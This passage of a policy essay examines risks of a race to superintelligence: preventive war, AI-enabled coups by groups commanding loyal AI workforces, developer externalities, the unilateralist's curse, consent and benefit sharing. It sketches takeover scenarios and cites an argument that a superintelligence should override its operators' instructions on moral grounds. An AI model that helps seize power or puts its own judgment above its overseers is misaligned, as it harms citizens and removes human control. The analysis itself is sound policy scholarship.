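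Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more worried. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that if superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, as some supporters of a race believe, China would have good reason to strike first. It might attack data centres and chip factories with conventional weapons or cyberattacks, gambling that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. The project would be hard to keep secret, because outsiders can monitor its energy use, supplies and staff. Security good enough to stop spies from stealing the research would protect the American lead but give China more reason to use force. They cite a war game about such a race in which the states that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

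### Why a preventive attack may be unlikely

Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably destroy another country's nuclear forces. It would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, in an attack with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. A perfect missile defence would be even harder to build, and a rival could get around it by smuggling bombs in beforehand. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that fell behind in AI would keep its most important protection and have much less reason to start a war.

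Leaders act on their beliefs even when they are wrong. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might attack to prevent an advantage that was never possible. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

Disbelief in superintelligence probably makes an attack less likely for now. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. According to *IAPS's Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that current kinds of language model will lead to superintelligence. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, suggests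 that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach superintelligence first and then make better use of it. But leaders may stop doubting as AI improves. Disbelief would be hardest to maintain if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely in that case.

An attack might also fail. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would be unreliable, and governments would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to strike. Sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations would be easier, but Mueller notes that attacks small enough to conceal may do less damage.

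In the RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They thought a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop somebody else getting one, so the attacker could be the country that had won the race. These reasons to doubt that war would start apply best to a planned attack, and less well to a crisis over Taiwan in which each government already expects the other to shoot.

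### Who would suffer in a war between great powers

A war over AI could endanger all of humanity, mainly through nuclear weapons. Missile strikes on data centres, or even a long conventional war in the Taiwan Strait, could kill huge numbers of people and wreck trade without permanently damaging humanity's prospects.

Jehn and colleagues expect the direct harm from a nuclear war to fall on the nuclear-armed states, their allies and their opponents. Smoke from burning cities could then block sunlight around the world, cooling the climate and ruining harvests in countries that had taken no part. The far north would suffer some of the worst cooling. The Southern Hemisphere has no nuclear-armed states, and its oceans would moderate the cooling. Australia, New Zealand and Argentina therefore have better prospects than most countries, though Australia's alliance with the United States might make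 it a target. Jehn and colleagues stress that their judgements about individual countries are illustrative, not a ranking.

A distant neutral country might gain power relative to the ruined belligerents, but it would be poorer and perhaps hungry. Both belligerents would be worse off than if they had stayed at peace. Either might still choose war if it thought the alternative was permanent submission, so a common interest in avoiding the war would not necessarily prevent it.

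### Seizing power with an AI that obeys

If a superintelligence stays under control and does whatever its owners want, the first people in danger might be the owners' fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country. The controllers might be a company, the leader of a government project or part of the security services.

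A coup ordinarily needs the help of many people, and soldiers or officials can refuse, but AI could do their work instead. Fearon summarises a 2025 report on "AI-enabled coups" by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The report describes how heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI projects could create an AI workforce loyal only to them, perhaps secretly. That workforce might control armies of robots and drones.

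After taking over at home, the same group could turn on other countries. Patell and Guest suggest that a state might use such power to develop new weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks and run skilful influence campaigns, but they stress that all this is speculative. Nuclear-armed countries might be able to resist. According to Fearon, the side willing to run the greater risk can prevail in a conflict between nuclear-armed states, while strength counts for more in conflicts between other states. This is why North Korea can be secure against much stronger enemies. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and those weapons do not protect citizens from their own government.

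If people could overthrow the new rulers, the disaster might be temporary, like the ten-year empire that Bostrom classed as endurable. A superintelligence might make a successful revolt impossible by watching for dissent, manipulating opinion and commanding forces that never mutiny. Rendall and colleagues consider the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, and add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. Permanent tyranny over the whole world could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

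Officials may use the word "existential" for something narrower than a threat to all of humanity. Patell and Guest use it for threats to the survival of particular countries. A conquest that ended one state would be existential in their sense, but it would endanger everybody only if the conqueror had the means and desire to go further.

An AI-enabled seizure of power is a global danger because it could reach everyone except the winners, but not everyone has an interest in preventing it, since whoever succeeded would benefit. A developer who loses control of a superintelligence, by contrast, is among its victims. Warnings about loss of control therefore give developers who believe them a selfish reason to stop, whereas convincing ambitious people that they could rule the world may give them a reason to continue.

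Most people, including most citizens of the winning country, would still want to prevent a global seizure of power. Even people who would like to rule the world may not expect to succeed. A leader who saw a one-in-ten chance of winning and a nine-in-ten chance of living under a rival might gladly accept rules that stopped everyone from taking power. That leader would have less reason to accept them after pulling far ahead, so the shared interest in such rules is strongest while the outcome is uncertain.

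Progress on alignment can make this danger worse, because a would-be dictator needs an AI that reliably obeys. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence should put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. They doubt that a hurried, secret project would leave enough time to work out how to build one that does. Whoever chose the principles would also hold a good deal of power.

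### Unequal exposure

Even a pandemic that endangered all of humanity would put some people in more danger than others. *Socioeconomic inequality and decomposition of core capacity in global health security* finds that rich countries consistently score higher than poorer ones on capacity to handle health emergencies. Jehn and colleagues describe African societies as highly vulnerable to pandemics. By February 2022, there were 35 countries that had received fewer than one Covid vaccine dose for every two inhabitants, and 31 of them were low- or middle-income, according to *Bridging international borders through global health diplomacy*.

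Critics also worry that this language crowds out other concerns. *The biomedical securitization of global health* argues that treating health mainly as a matter of security pushes aside aims such as equity and social justice. One can make a similar complaint about AI. When software wrongly labels someone a benefit fraudster, or a man uses it to make fake pornography of a classmate, particular people are suffering now. They may reasonably ask why a hypothetical threat to the whole species should get so much attention.

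The usual reply is that a danger can threaten everyone without harming everyone equally. *Global health security and universal health coverage* found that the countries most at risk from health emergencies had the weakest capacity to handle them, but also noted that an outbreak in one district can become a global problem. If a superintelligence caused human extinction, wealth might help some people live a little longer, but everyone would die.

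Rich countries are not always the safest. They would be among the first targets in a nuclear war. Jehn and colleagues report that farming regions that use little fertiliser or pesticide would probably keep up their harvests if electricity and industry collapsed, unlike regions that depend on these chemicals. The United States scored among the highest for health security but did badly in the Covid pandemic, partly because political will and social cohesion were weak.

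This reply works well for extinction but less well for disasters that leave survivors. Governments that kept Covid out protected their people very well for two years while the virus spread elsewhere, despite the claim in some of the health literature that no country is safe until every country is. A wealthy island that expects to survive a catastrophe may prefer to spend its money on border controls and food stores rather than on preventing the catastrophe for everyone. The countries left most exposed may also have the least say in the institutions meant to protect them.

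The reply also doesn't show that the threat to everyone should come first. Its priority depends on how likely and severe the threat is, and on how much good a given effort to reduce it would do compared with helping people whom AI is already harming. Someone can accept that an engineered pandemic would endanger the whole world and still think that the next million dollars should go to the people already being harmed.

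The reply is least useful against a seizure of power, where inequality is itself the harm because a few people would gain control over everyone else's lives.

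## When one developer's decision puts everyone at risk

A company that builds a dangerous AI system keeps much of the profit if the system works, but people who had no say in the decision share the loss if it doesn't. Economists call a loss that falls on people who didn't make the decision an externality. When a factory poisons a river, for example, the fishermen downstream lose part of their catch.

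The gap between private and public costs becomes enormous when the damage could include everyone's death. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering whether to train a system that has a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people on Earth. If we value each life at only $1 million, although government agencies in rich countries often use a much higher figure when they assess safety rules, killing everyone would be a loss of $8.2 quadrillion, and a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of $82 trillion. The shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected financial loss is at most $10 billion.

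If the system would earn the company $50 billion, training it looks like a good investment to the shareholders. They would also refuse to spend $6 billion to halve the risk, because that would be worth only $5 billion to them, even though it would be worth $41 trillion to the world.

Courts normally narrow this gap by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but after human extinction there would be nobody to sue. Even a disaster that killed one person in a thousand would cost $8.2 trillion at the same price per life, and the company could pay only about an eighth of that before going bankrupt. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) therefore suggest a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers would consider compensating people for being exposed to a risk, whether or not the harm happens. They think this matters most when the victims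 would be dead or the culprit could not pay.

Bengio compares AI developers to fossil fuel companies and to the makers of thalidomide, a drug with horrible side effects, because ignoring the harm to everyone else was profitable in each case. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that AI developers also choose which categories of risk to examine, set the thresholds, and decide whether their own safeguards are good enough. Better science would not change who makes these decisions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to use them.

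### Developers risk their own lives too

The obvious reply is that the people running the company would die along with everyone else. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call loss of control a "public cost" because it threatens a developer and its rivals alike. Unlike a factory owner, who can live upstream of the factory's pollution, a developer could not avoid the harm from a superintelligence.

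This does give developers a selfish reason to be careful. Hardly anyone would train a system they believed had a 90% chance of killing them and their children, whatever it paid. But at lower probabilities the effect can be small. Suppose 5,000 people own or run the company in the example, and each values their own life at $100 million. A 1% chance of losing all those lives adds $5 billion to the expected cost, for a total of $15 billion. The project still looks profitable, and the calculation still leaves out almost all of the $82 trillion.

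A developer thinking only of itself may take a risk that others would refuse, because the gains could be wildly unequal. A founder who values their own life at $100 million would want at least $1 million for taking a 1% risk of death, and might expect to make billions, while a farmer in Kenya runs the same risk and may get nothing. Selfishness would be a better guide if everyone faced the same bargain. If everyone valued their life at $1 million, the risk would cost each person $10,000. If they all gained $20,000 from the system and felt the same way about risk, a selfish developer would make the choice that everyone else wanted.

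People also differ in how much they want superintelligence to come soon. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn think it might eventually stop ageing from limiting how long people live. Someone who cares a lot about their own survival could therefore prefer a fast, somewhat dangerous path to a slow, safe one that they would not live to see completed. That gamble might be reasonable for a 75-year-old developer but terrible for a seven-year-old, who would still be alive when the slow path reached superintelligence.

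Fear of death also restrains only people who believe they are in danger. Bengio observes that when future risks are so uncertain, a group of developers can easily convince themselves that they will find an adequate solution in time. Other developers may believe in the danger but think that stopping would not reduce it. If a rival is going to train an equally dangerous system next month, a developer that stops gives up the profit and still faces much the same chance of dying.

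### Safety as a global public good

When one developer's decision can put everyone at risk, one company's restraint achieves very little unless the others show it too. Protection from a runaway superintelligence is what economists call a global public good, like a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company making its AI safer pays the whole cost but protects its competitors just as much as itself, so each company is tempted to spend too little and rely on the others.

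This idea has supporters in both leading AI countries. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Gardels, describes a September 2024 meeting in Venice of Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Stuart Russell and Bengio. Blomquist and colleagues read the resulting statement as treating both safety procedures and ways of checking that others follow them as public goods in their own right.

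*Why we need to focus on global public goods*, published by Resources, explains that public goods differ in how individual efforts combine. A single country could deflect an asteroid for the whole world and would have strong reason to do so. Limiting climate change depends on the total of all countries' emissions. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because the disease could spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it. Smallpox might still exist if health workers in Somalia had not isolated the last endemic patient in 1977 and vaccinated his contacts.

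AI safety has something in common with all of these. One laboratory could discover a reliable alignment method and share it, much as one country could deflect the asteroid. But every developer able to build a superintelligence would then have to use the method. If nine developers ran no risk and a tenth ran a 20% risk of disaster, the world would face a 20% risk, and the nine could not lower it by improving their own systems.

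The least careful developer matters most when several developers could each cause the disaster alone and nobody could stop it once it started. If only one company can build a superintelligence, the risk depends on how careful that company is. If the careful developers have AI strong enough to contain a rogue system, their strength may matter more than the least careful company's negligence.

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, expects a large enough group of competitors to include at least one team willing to build superintelligence without adequate safeguards. He imagines that making a system safe takes six months of work after everything else is finished. In a close race, a team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. Publishing code and research openly could make the race closer by letting more teams catch up, but it would also make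 it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself.

Carelessness can also spread to developers who started out careful. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. It argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other companies might still release dangerous ones. It also criticises the policy for letting competition make OpenAI more tolerant of releasing dangerous capabilities, when competition could equally be a reason for more caution.

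Calling safety a global public good has drawbacks, which Blomquist and colleagues discuss at length. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and governments that create most of the danger may find it easier to avoid blame. Safety research can also be hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Better ways to understand what happens inside a model might help people supervise it, but might also help a less careful developer build a stronger one. Companies that have to share their discoveries may also spend less on making them. These drawbacks don't change the underlying problem, but they mean that asking everyone to contribute isn't enough to solve it.

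### The unilateralist's curse

A developer may go too far even without greed or competition. Suppose that every developer cares only about the good of humanity and honestly tries to work out whether the next step is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that they will still take too many dangerous steps if each acts on its own judgement. Any one of them can take a step alone, so it happens if the most optimistic developer thinks it is safe, even if all the others disagree.

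Suppose ten developers could each take a step that is in fact unsafe, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. In general, if N developers each have an independent probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which gets closer to 100% as N grows.

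The result resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions. If bidders' guesses about the value of an oil field are right on average, the highest guess is probably too high, and the bidder who made it wins and overpays. Averaging many people's guesses reduces the error, but acting on the most extreme guess increases it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The example also shows why the unilateralist's curse is worse when nobody can undo the action.

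The 65% figure assumes that the developers make mistakes independently, but real developers may not, because they hire from the same universities, read the same papers and use similar tests. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance of a mistake would be 10%, the same as for a single developer. The table compares these two extremes with a middle case, in which all ten share one verdict half the time and judge independently the other half.

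| Number of developers | Always independent | Shared verdict half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

Correlated judgements thus weaken the curse, as long as each developer's chance of error stays the same. But they also make the best remedy, a majority vote, less effective. If ten developers judge independently and agree to go ahead only when at least six think the step is safe, the chance of a mistake falls to about 0.015%. If they always think alike, a vote is no better than asking one of them. Shared beliefs may also be unusually optimistic, which would raise everyone's chance of error above 10%.

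There is some reason to expect such optimism. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg point out that some people can't take a step only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. The companies that can build frontier AI are the ones that thought building it was worthwhile. A researcher who concluded in 2015 that superintelligence was too dangerous to pursue probably doesn't run one of these companies today.

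An actor who knows about the curse can partly correct for it without consulting anyone, by asking how good the step would be if everyone else had considered it and decided against it. That is the only case in which the actor's decision makes a difference. In one simple model, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg calculate that an actor in a group of four should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation (a typical-sized error) above zero, while an actor alone could go ahead on any positive estimate.

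They also suggest that actors share their evidence, defer to existing laws, or hold a vote and abide by it. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused certain experiments combining DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in California the following February. National laws are less helpful when the danger crosses borders, because the most optimistic country then decides for all.

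Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg admit that people who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, and a rule of deferring to the majority might have stopped him. The case for deferring is stronger when a mistake would be permanent, as with an uncontrolled superintelligence. But their model leaves out competition and profit, which give real developers further reasons to go ahead, so removing the unilateralist's curse would not by itself make them careful enough.

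### Imposing a risk without consent

Showing that the expected benefits outweigh the harms could answer the argument so far. Another argument is that building superintelligence may wrong people even then, because most of them never agreed to take the risk. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still receive "her share of the risk". They conclude that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits, but one can also ask whether anyone had the right to endanger her.

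The argument runs roughly as follows. Killing someone without their agreement is normally wrong, even if it would benefit others. Deliberately exposing someone to a serious chance of death is wrong for similar reasons, unless they agreed to it or did something to justify it, such as attacking somebody. Building a superintelligence would expose billions of people to that kind of risk, and most of them have neither agreed to it nor attacked anybody. Building it would therefore be wrong, at least until the chance of disaster was very small.

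Philosophers have struggled to say when a chance of harming others becomes serious. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked how small a probability of violating someone's rights must be before imposing it no longer violates them. If no probability is small enough, almost every action is forbidden. Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), instead proposed that everyone has a claim not to be exposed to danger by others, but that this claim can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage.

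Hansson's test doesn't require everyone's signature, which is useful because the demand for consent faces an immediate practical difficulty.

#### Nobody could get everyone's agreement

Many of the world's 8.2 billion people are too young or too ill to consent to anything, and future generations cannot consent either. Among so many people, somebody would refuse almost any proposal. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. When every member of a group has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides for all. In their example from Norse mythology, the god Baldr can return from the dead if everything in the world weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses and he stays dead. A rule requiring everyone's consent would probably prevent superintelligence, but it would probably also have prevented the smallpox eradication campaign.

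This defeats a demand for unanimous consent, but it doesn't follow that a company may proceed without asking anybody. When unanimous agreement is impossible, people normally look for the nearest fair substitute, such as a public decision by representatives. Roussel and colleagues describe the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in", which is a much weaker requirement than unanimity. One signatory, writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, described the industry as gambling with humanity's future.

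It is also unclear whose support should count. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider a case in which two of the three actors able to take a step favour it, but nearly all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. A vote among the three would approve the step. Bostrom and his colleagues think including everyone affected might be morally better, but they leave the question open.

#### Ordinary life imposes risks too

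Driving to a restaurant puts pedestrians in danger, and no driver asks their permission. Bostrom gives an estimate of 1.2 million road deaths a year worldwide, or about one person in 6,800. A developer might argue that if we accept that risk for the convenience of cars, we have no principled objection to a technology that could cure diseases.

The comparison works well for small risks. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone would mean about eight deaths on average, fewer than many ordinary industries cause. A one-in-a-million chance would mean 8,200. But a 1% chance would mean 82 million, almost seventy times the number of people killed on roads each year. Anyone who argues against imposing risk without consent therefore has to specify how much risk is too much, and the argument has little force against someone who thinks the chance of disaster is one in a billion.

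Traffic also passes Hansson's test fairly well. Most people who face danger from cars also benefit from roads, if only through deliveries and ambulances. Drivers need licences and insurance, and they follow rules that the public can change. If a rule turns out to be a mistake, a later government can correct it. The girl in Azerbaijan has no comparable way to influence a laboratory in San Francisco, and if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

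Still, a rule against imposing risks could do a lot of damage if regulators applied it to everything new. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn warn against discouraging useful experiments and innovation. Inventors usually receive only part of the benefit they create. If a law made them pay for every harm without rewarding them for the benefits to others, they might invent too little, and the result could be worse than having no such law. This qualifies the invented example at the start, which counted $82 trillion of expected losses but put no value on how the system might benefit people outside the company.

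#### Delay also costs lives

Those outside benefits could include saving many lives. Bostrom notes that almost 1% of the human population dies each year. If a superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, postponing it by a year might lead to tens of millions more deaths, and the people who died would not have consented to the delay.

People who want to slow down AI development can't assume that delay is harmless. In a world of 8.2 billion people, lowering the risk of extinction by almost one percentage point would save a little under 82 million lives on average, about as many as would be lost because of a year's delay. A ten-year delay that lowered the risk from 10% to 5% would save 410 million lives on average, but more people than that might die because of it.

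However, this calculation depends on three assumptions that favour speed. The first is that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths at once. If it prevented only one death in ten, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point. The second is that nothing short of superintelligence could prevent these deaths, although more limited AI systems may be able to discover drugs. The third is that only people alive now count. Bostrom says that if future generations matter equally, reducing existential risk is clearly important, but it is unclear whether getting the benefits sooner is. An earlier superintelligence could reduce other existential risks, such as those from engineered diseases, but only if people kept control of it.

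Bengio replies that a quick doubling of life expectancy would not be worth the risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom. He would rather "find the cure for cancer a bit later" and use the time for safety research. His comparison leaves out the size of the risk, which is mainly what people disagree about. Delay is hard to justify if the chance of disaster is one in a million, but easy to justify if it is 10% and more time would help.

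Consent matters as well as the number of lives saved or lost. A patient dying of cancer may choose to take an experimental drug that could kill them, but they may not put it in the water supply, even if it would probably save more people than it killed. Many people also think killing someone is morally different from failing to save them, and on that view a developer that causes extinction does something worse than a government that delays a cure. But a government that bans the research also prevents people from seeking treatment, and the sick have a legitimate complaint if the ban lasts longer than safety requires.

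### Whether governments can consent on people's behalf

Elected governments already accept some risks on behalf of their citizens. They license nuclear power stations, approve vaccines with rare side effects and sometimes send people to war. Citizens who disagree can vote, protest or go to court, and those who agree can change their minds at the next election. It would be far better for a legislature to openly debate a small risk from AI and decide to accept it than for a company's board to make that decision.

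An election is weak evidence that people accept a particular danger. Voters choose among parties that disagree about taxes, schools and much else, and most have never voted on superintelligence. A majority vote cannot make everything permissible. Few people think that 60% of a country could rightly agree to a lottery that might kill the other 40%, and a serious risk of extinction would fall on everyone, including children who cannot vote. Democratic approval also usually gets part of its authority from being reversible, and a decision that led to extinction could not be reversed.

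It is much harder to defend a government's consent on behalf of foreigners. The US government answers to American voters, not Kenyans, so at most it can accept the risk for its own citizens, who are around 4% of the world's people. Kenya's government has a better claim to speak for Kenyans, and could in principle accept or reject the risk through a treaty. A dictator's consent would be less legitimate, since the people who bore the risk would have had no say in choosing him. And if each government decides alone, the unilateralist's curse applies to governments as well as companies.

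A country that goes ahead might claim self-defence, arguing that a rival will otherwise build a superintelligence first. That could justify some risk to the rival, but it is harder to see how it justifies a risk to the many countries that threaten nobody.

### What people say when pollsters ask

Polls are evidence about whether the public would consent, though a poll result is not itself consent. A YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults in February 2025 found that 60% favoured banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. In the same survey, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. Only 9% trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

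Americans have answered similar questions in much the same way. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered US voters in late September 2026. The firm defined superintelligent AI as "smarter than humans at nearly everything", giving scientific research, strategy and persuasion as examples. Of those surveyed, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier Future of Life Institute polling in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

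The last of these questions contains a condition, and people who answer yes may be happy to have superintelligence once that condition is met. Polls about AI in general also show a preference for care over prohibition. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it. In an AP-NORC poll the following month, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted people to keep control of it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

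Many people seem to take the most extreme danger seriously. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But the computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on the results, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. People can also be concerned about a threat without thinking it likely or being willing to give up much to avoid it.

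Opinion in continental Europe looks less settled. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a nine-country survey about AI in general, not superintelligence. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, 41% to 45% of people gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. The survey found demand for rules but not for bans.

These polls make it hard for a developer to claim that the public has agreed to the risk. They don't show that people have considered the harms of delay and still rejected the risk, because questions about whether companies should build superintelligence rarely mention the diseases it might cure. The polls also come from Europe and the United States, so they leave out most of the world's people.

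## Whether everyone should share in the benefits

People have an obvious complaint if they bear a risk they never agreed to while others keep the benefits. There are also reasons to share the benefits of AI that would hold even if it were perfectly safe. Hardly anyone objects to the general idea of sharing them, and some developers have promised to do it, but "everyone should benefit" can mean anything from a free chatbot to a share of a company's profits.

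### What the principles promise

Bostrom's common good principle, as quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, is that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and to serve ethical ideals that are widely held. Because of the word "only", a government would break the principle if it built a superintelligence to enrich its own citizens and let foreigners have whatever was left over. But the principle doesn't specify how much each person should get, so a very unequal distribution might satisfy it.

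In January 2017, AI researchers and others met at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on their DNA guidelines in 1975, and drew up 23 principles for AI. Their shared benefit principle reads: "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." It covers all AI, not just superintelligence, and "as many people as possible" is weaker than "all", because a developer could say that reaching people without internet access was not possible. (A separate principle on the same list, about superintelligence, closely follows Bostrom's.)

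*AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collects reactions to that principle. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, worried that people would get only the benefits they could afford. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought the principle made sense, but said that adding up benefits is not the only way to think about ethics, and warned that it could justify severely harming a small group to make the wider community happier.

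OpenAI's 2018 charter is closer to Bostrom's principle. It commits the company to using any influence it gains over AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", using a legal term for a duty to put someone else's interests first. The company promises to stop competing with any other careful project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

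OpenAI's wording has changed. Fortune (2026) found that the company's filings for 2016 and 2017 referred to benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The charter promises broad distribution without promising that it will be even. In *Our principles*, Altman (April 2026) wrote that OpenAI wants everyone to be able to "have an excellent life", and that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone. He also reserved the right to change the principles as the company learns more.

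In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set the goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" and wrote that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) go further in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. They argue that everyone is entitled to actually become better off through advanced technology, not merely to have the chance.

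### Arguments for sharing widely

#### Compensation for bearing the risk

Bostrom and colleagues think the girl in Azerbaijan is owed a share of the benefits proportional to her share of the risk. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, similarly object to a future in which a few companies collect enormous profits although humanity at large "will have borne the risk".

This argument depends on everyone being exposed to the risk. If a failed system could harm only the people who built it, the girl would have no claim to compensation. The argument also gives a Swiss banker the same claim as a Kenyan farmer, because both would die in the same disaster.

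If each person wanted $10,000 for accepting a 1% risk of death, as in the earlier example, the world's population would be owed $82 trillion, more than half of the world's annual output. This compensation would have to be paid in the cases where the gamble succeeds, because people can't be paid after they die.

A developer owes people the most when its project is most dangerous, which is also when the project is hardest to defend. Compensating people afterwards would not show that the developer had been entitled to endanger them, just as a reckless driver's insurance doesn't make the driving acceptable. A developer would be misusing the argument if it claimed that sharing the benefits entitled it to take the risks.

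#### The greater value of extra wealth to poorer people

Money usually does more good for people who have less of it. Economists often assume that each doubling of income improves a person's life by the same amount. On that assumption, an extra $1,000 does about seventy times as much good for someone living on $1,000 a year as for someone living on $100,000.

This argument would be a reason to share the gains from AI even if AI posed no danger. It favours giving more to the poor, whereas the compensation argument favours equal shares. But it applies just as well to profits from oil or shoes. Someone who thinks that companies are entitled to keep those profits, or that heavy redistribution discourages work, will probably make the same objection to sharing the gains from AI.

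Bostrom and colleagues reply that superintelligence could make generosity extremely cheap. They imagine an economy in which 5% of output would give every person $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. The world economy would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings and is therefore less absurd than it sounds. A sufficiently rich country might end poverty everywhere with 0.1% of its income. Whether that country gave anything would then matter more than whether it gave 1% or 10%. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

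However, the rich might not run out of uses for their money. *Superintelligence 28* notes that extra wealth may keep more of its value if it can buy additional years of life, and not just more entertainment than a person has time to enjoy.

#### Agreement before anyone knows who will win

If two countries are equally likely to build superintelligence first, each has a selfish reason to agree now to share the gains. Suppose the winner would become a hundred times richer and the loser's income would stay the same. If each doubling of income is equally valuable, an even chance of becoming a hundred times richer is worth the same as becoming ten times richer for certain. Splitting the gains would give each country about fifty times its present income, so both should prefer to split.

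Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. The psychologist Joshua Greene stressed to Conn the value of making the commitment "before we know who really has it".

This argument depends on uncertainty about who will win, whether or not the risk is shared, and that uncertainty is already limited. The United States and China may have good reason to insure each other against losing, but self-interested bargainers would leave out Kenya, because it has almost no chance of winning and so has little to offer in return.

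The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Someone who didn't know whether they were American or Kenyan would want Kenya to share in the benefits. But this argument appeals to fairness, so it works only on people willing to set aside the advantages they know they have. The self-interested argument for sharing also gets weaker as one side pulls ahead. One commenter on *Superintelligence 28* expected everyone to support the common good principle before anyone had a lead, and the leader to abandon it later.

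#### A weaker motive to race

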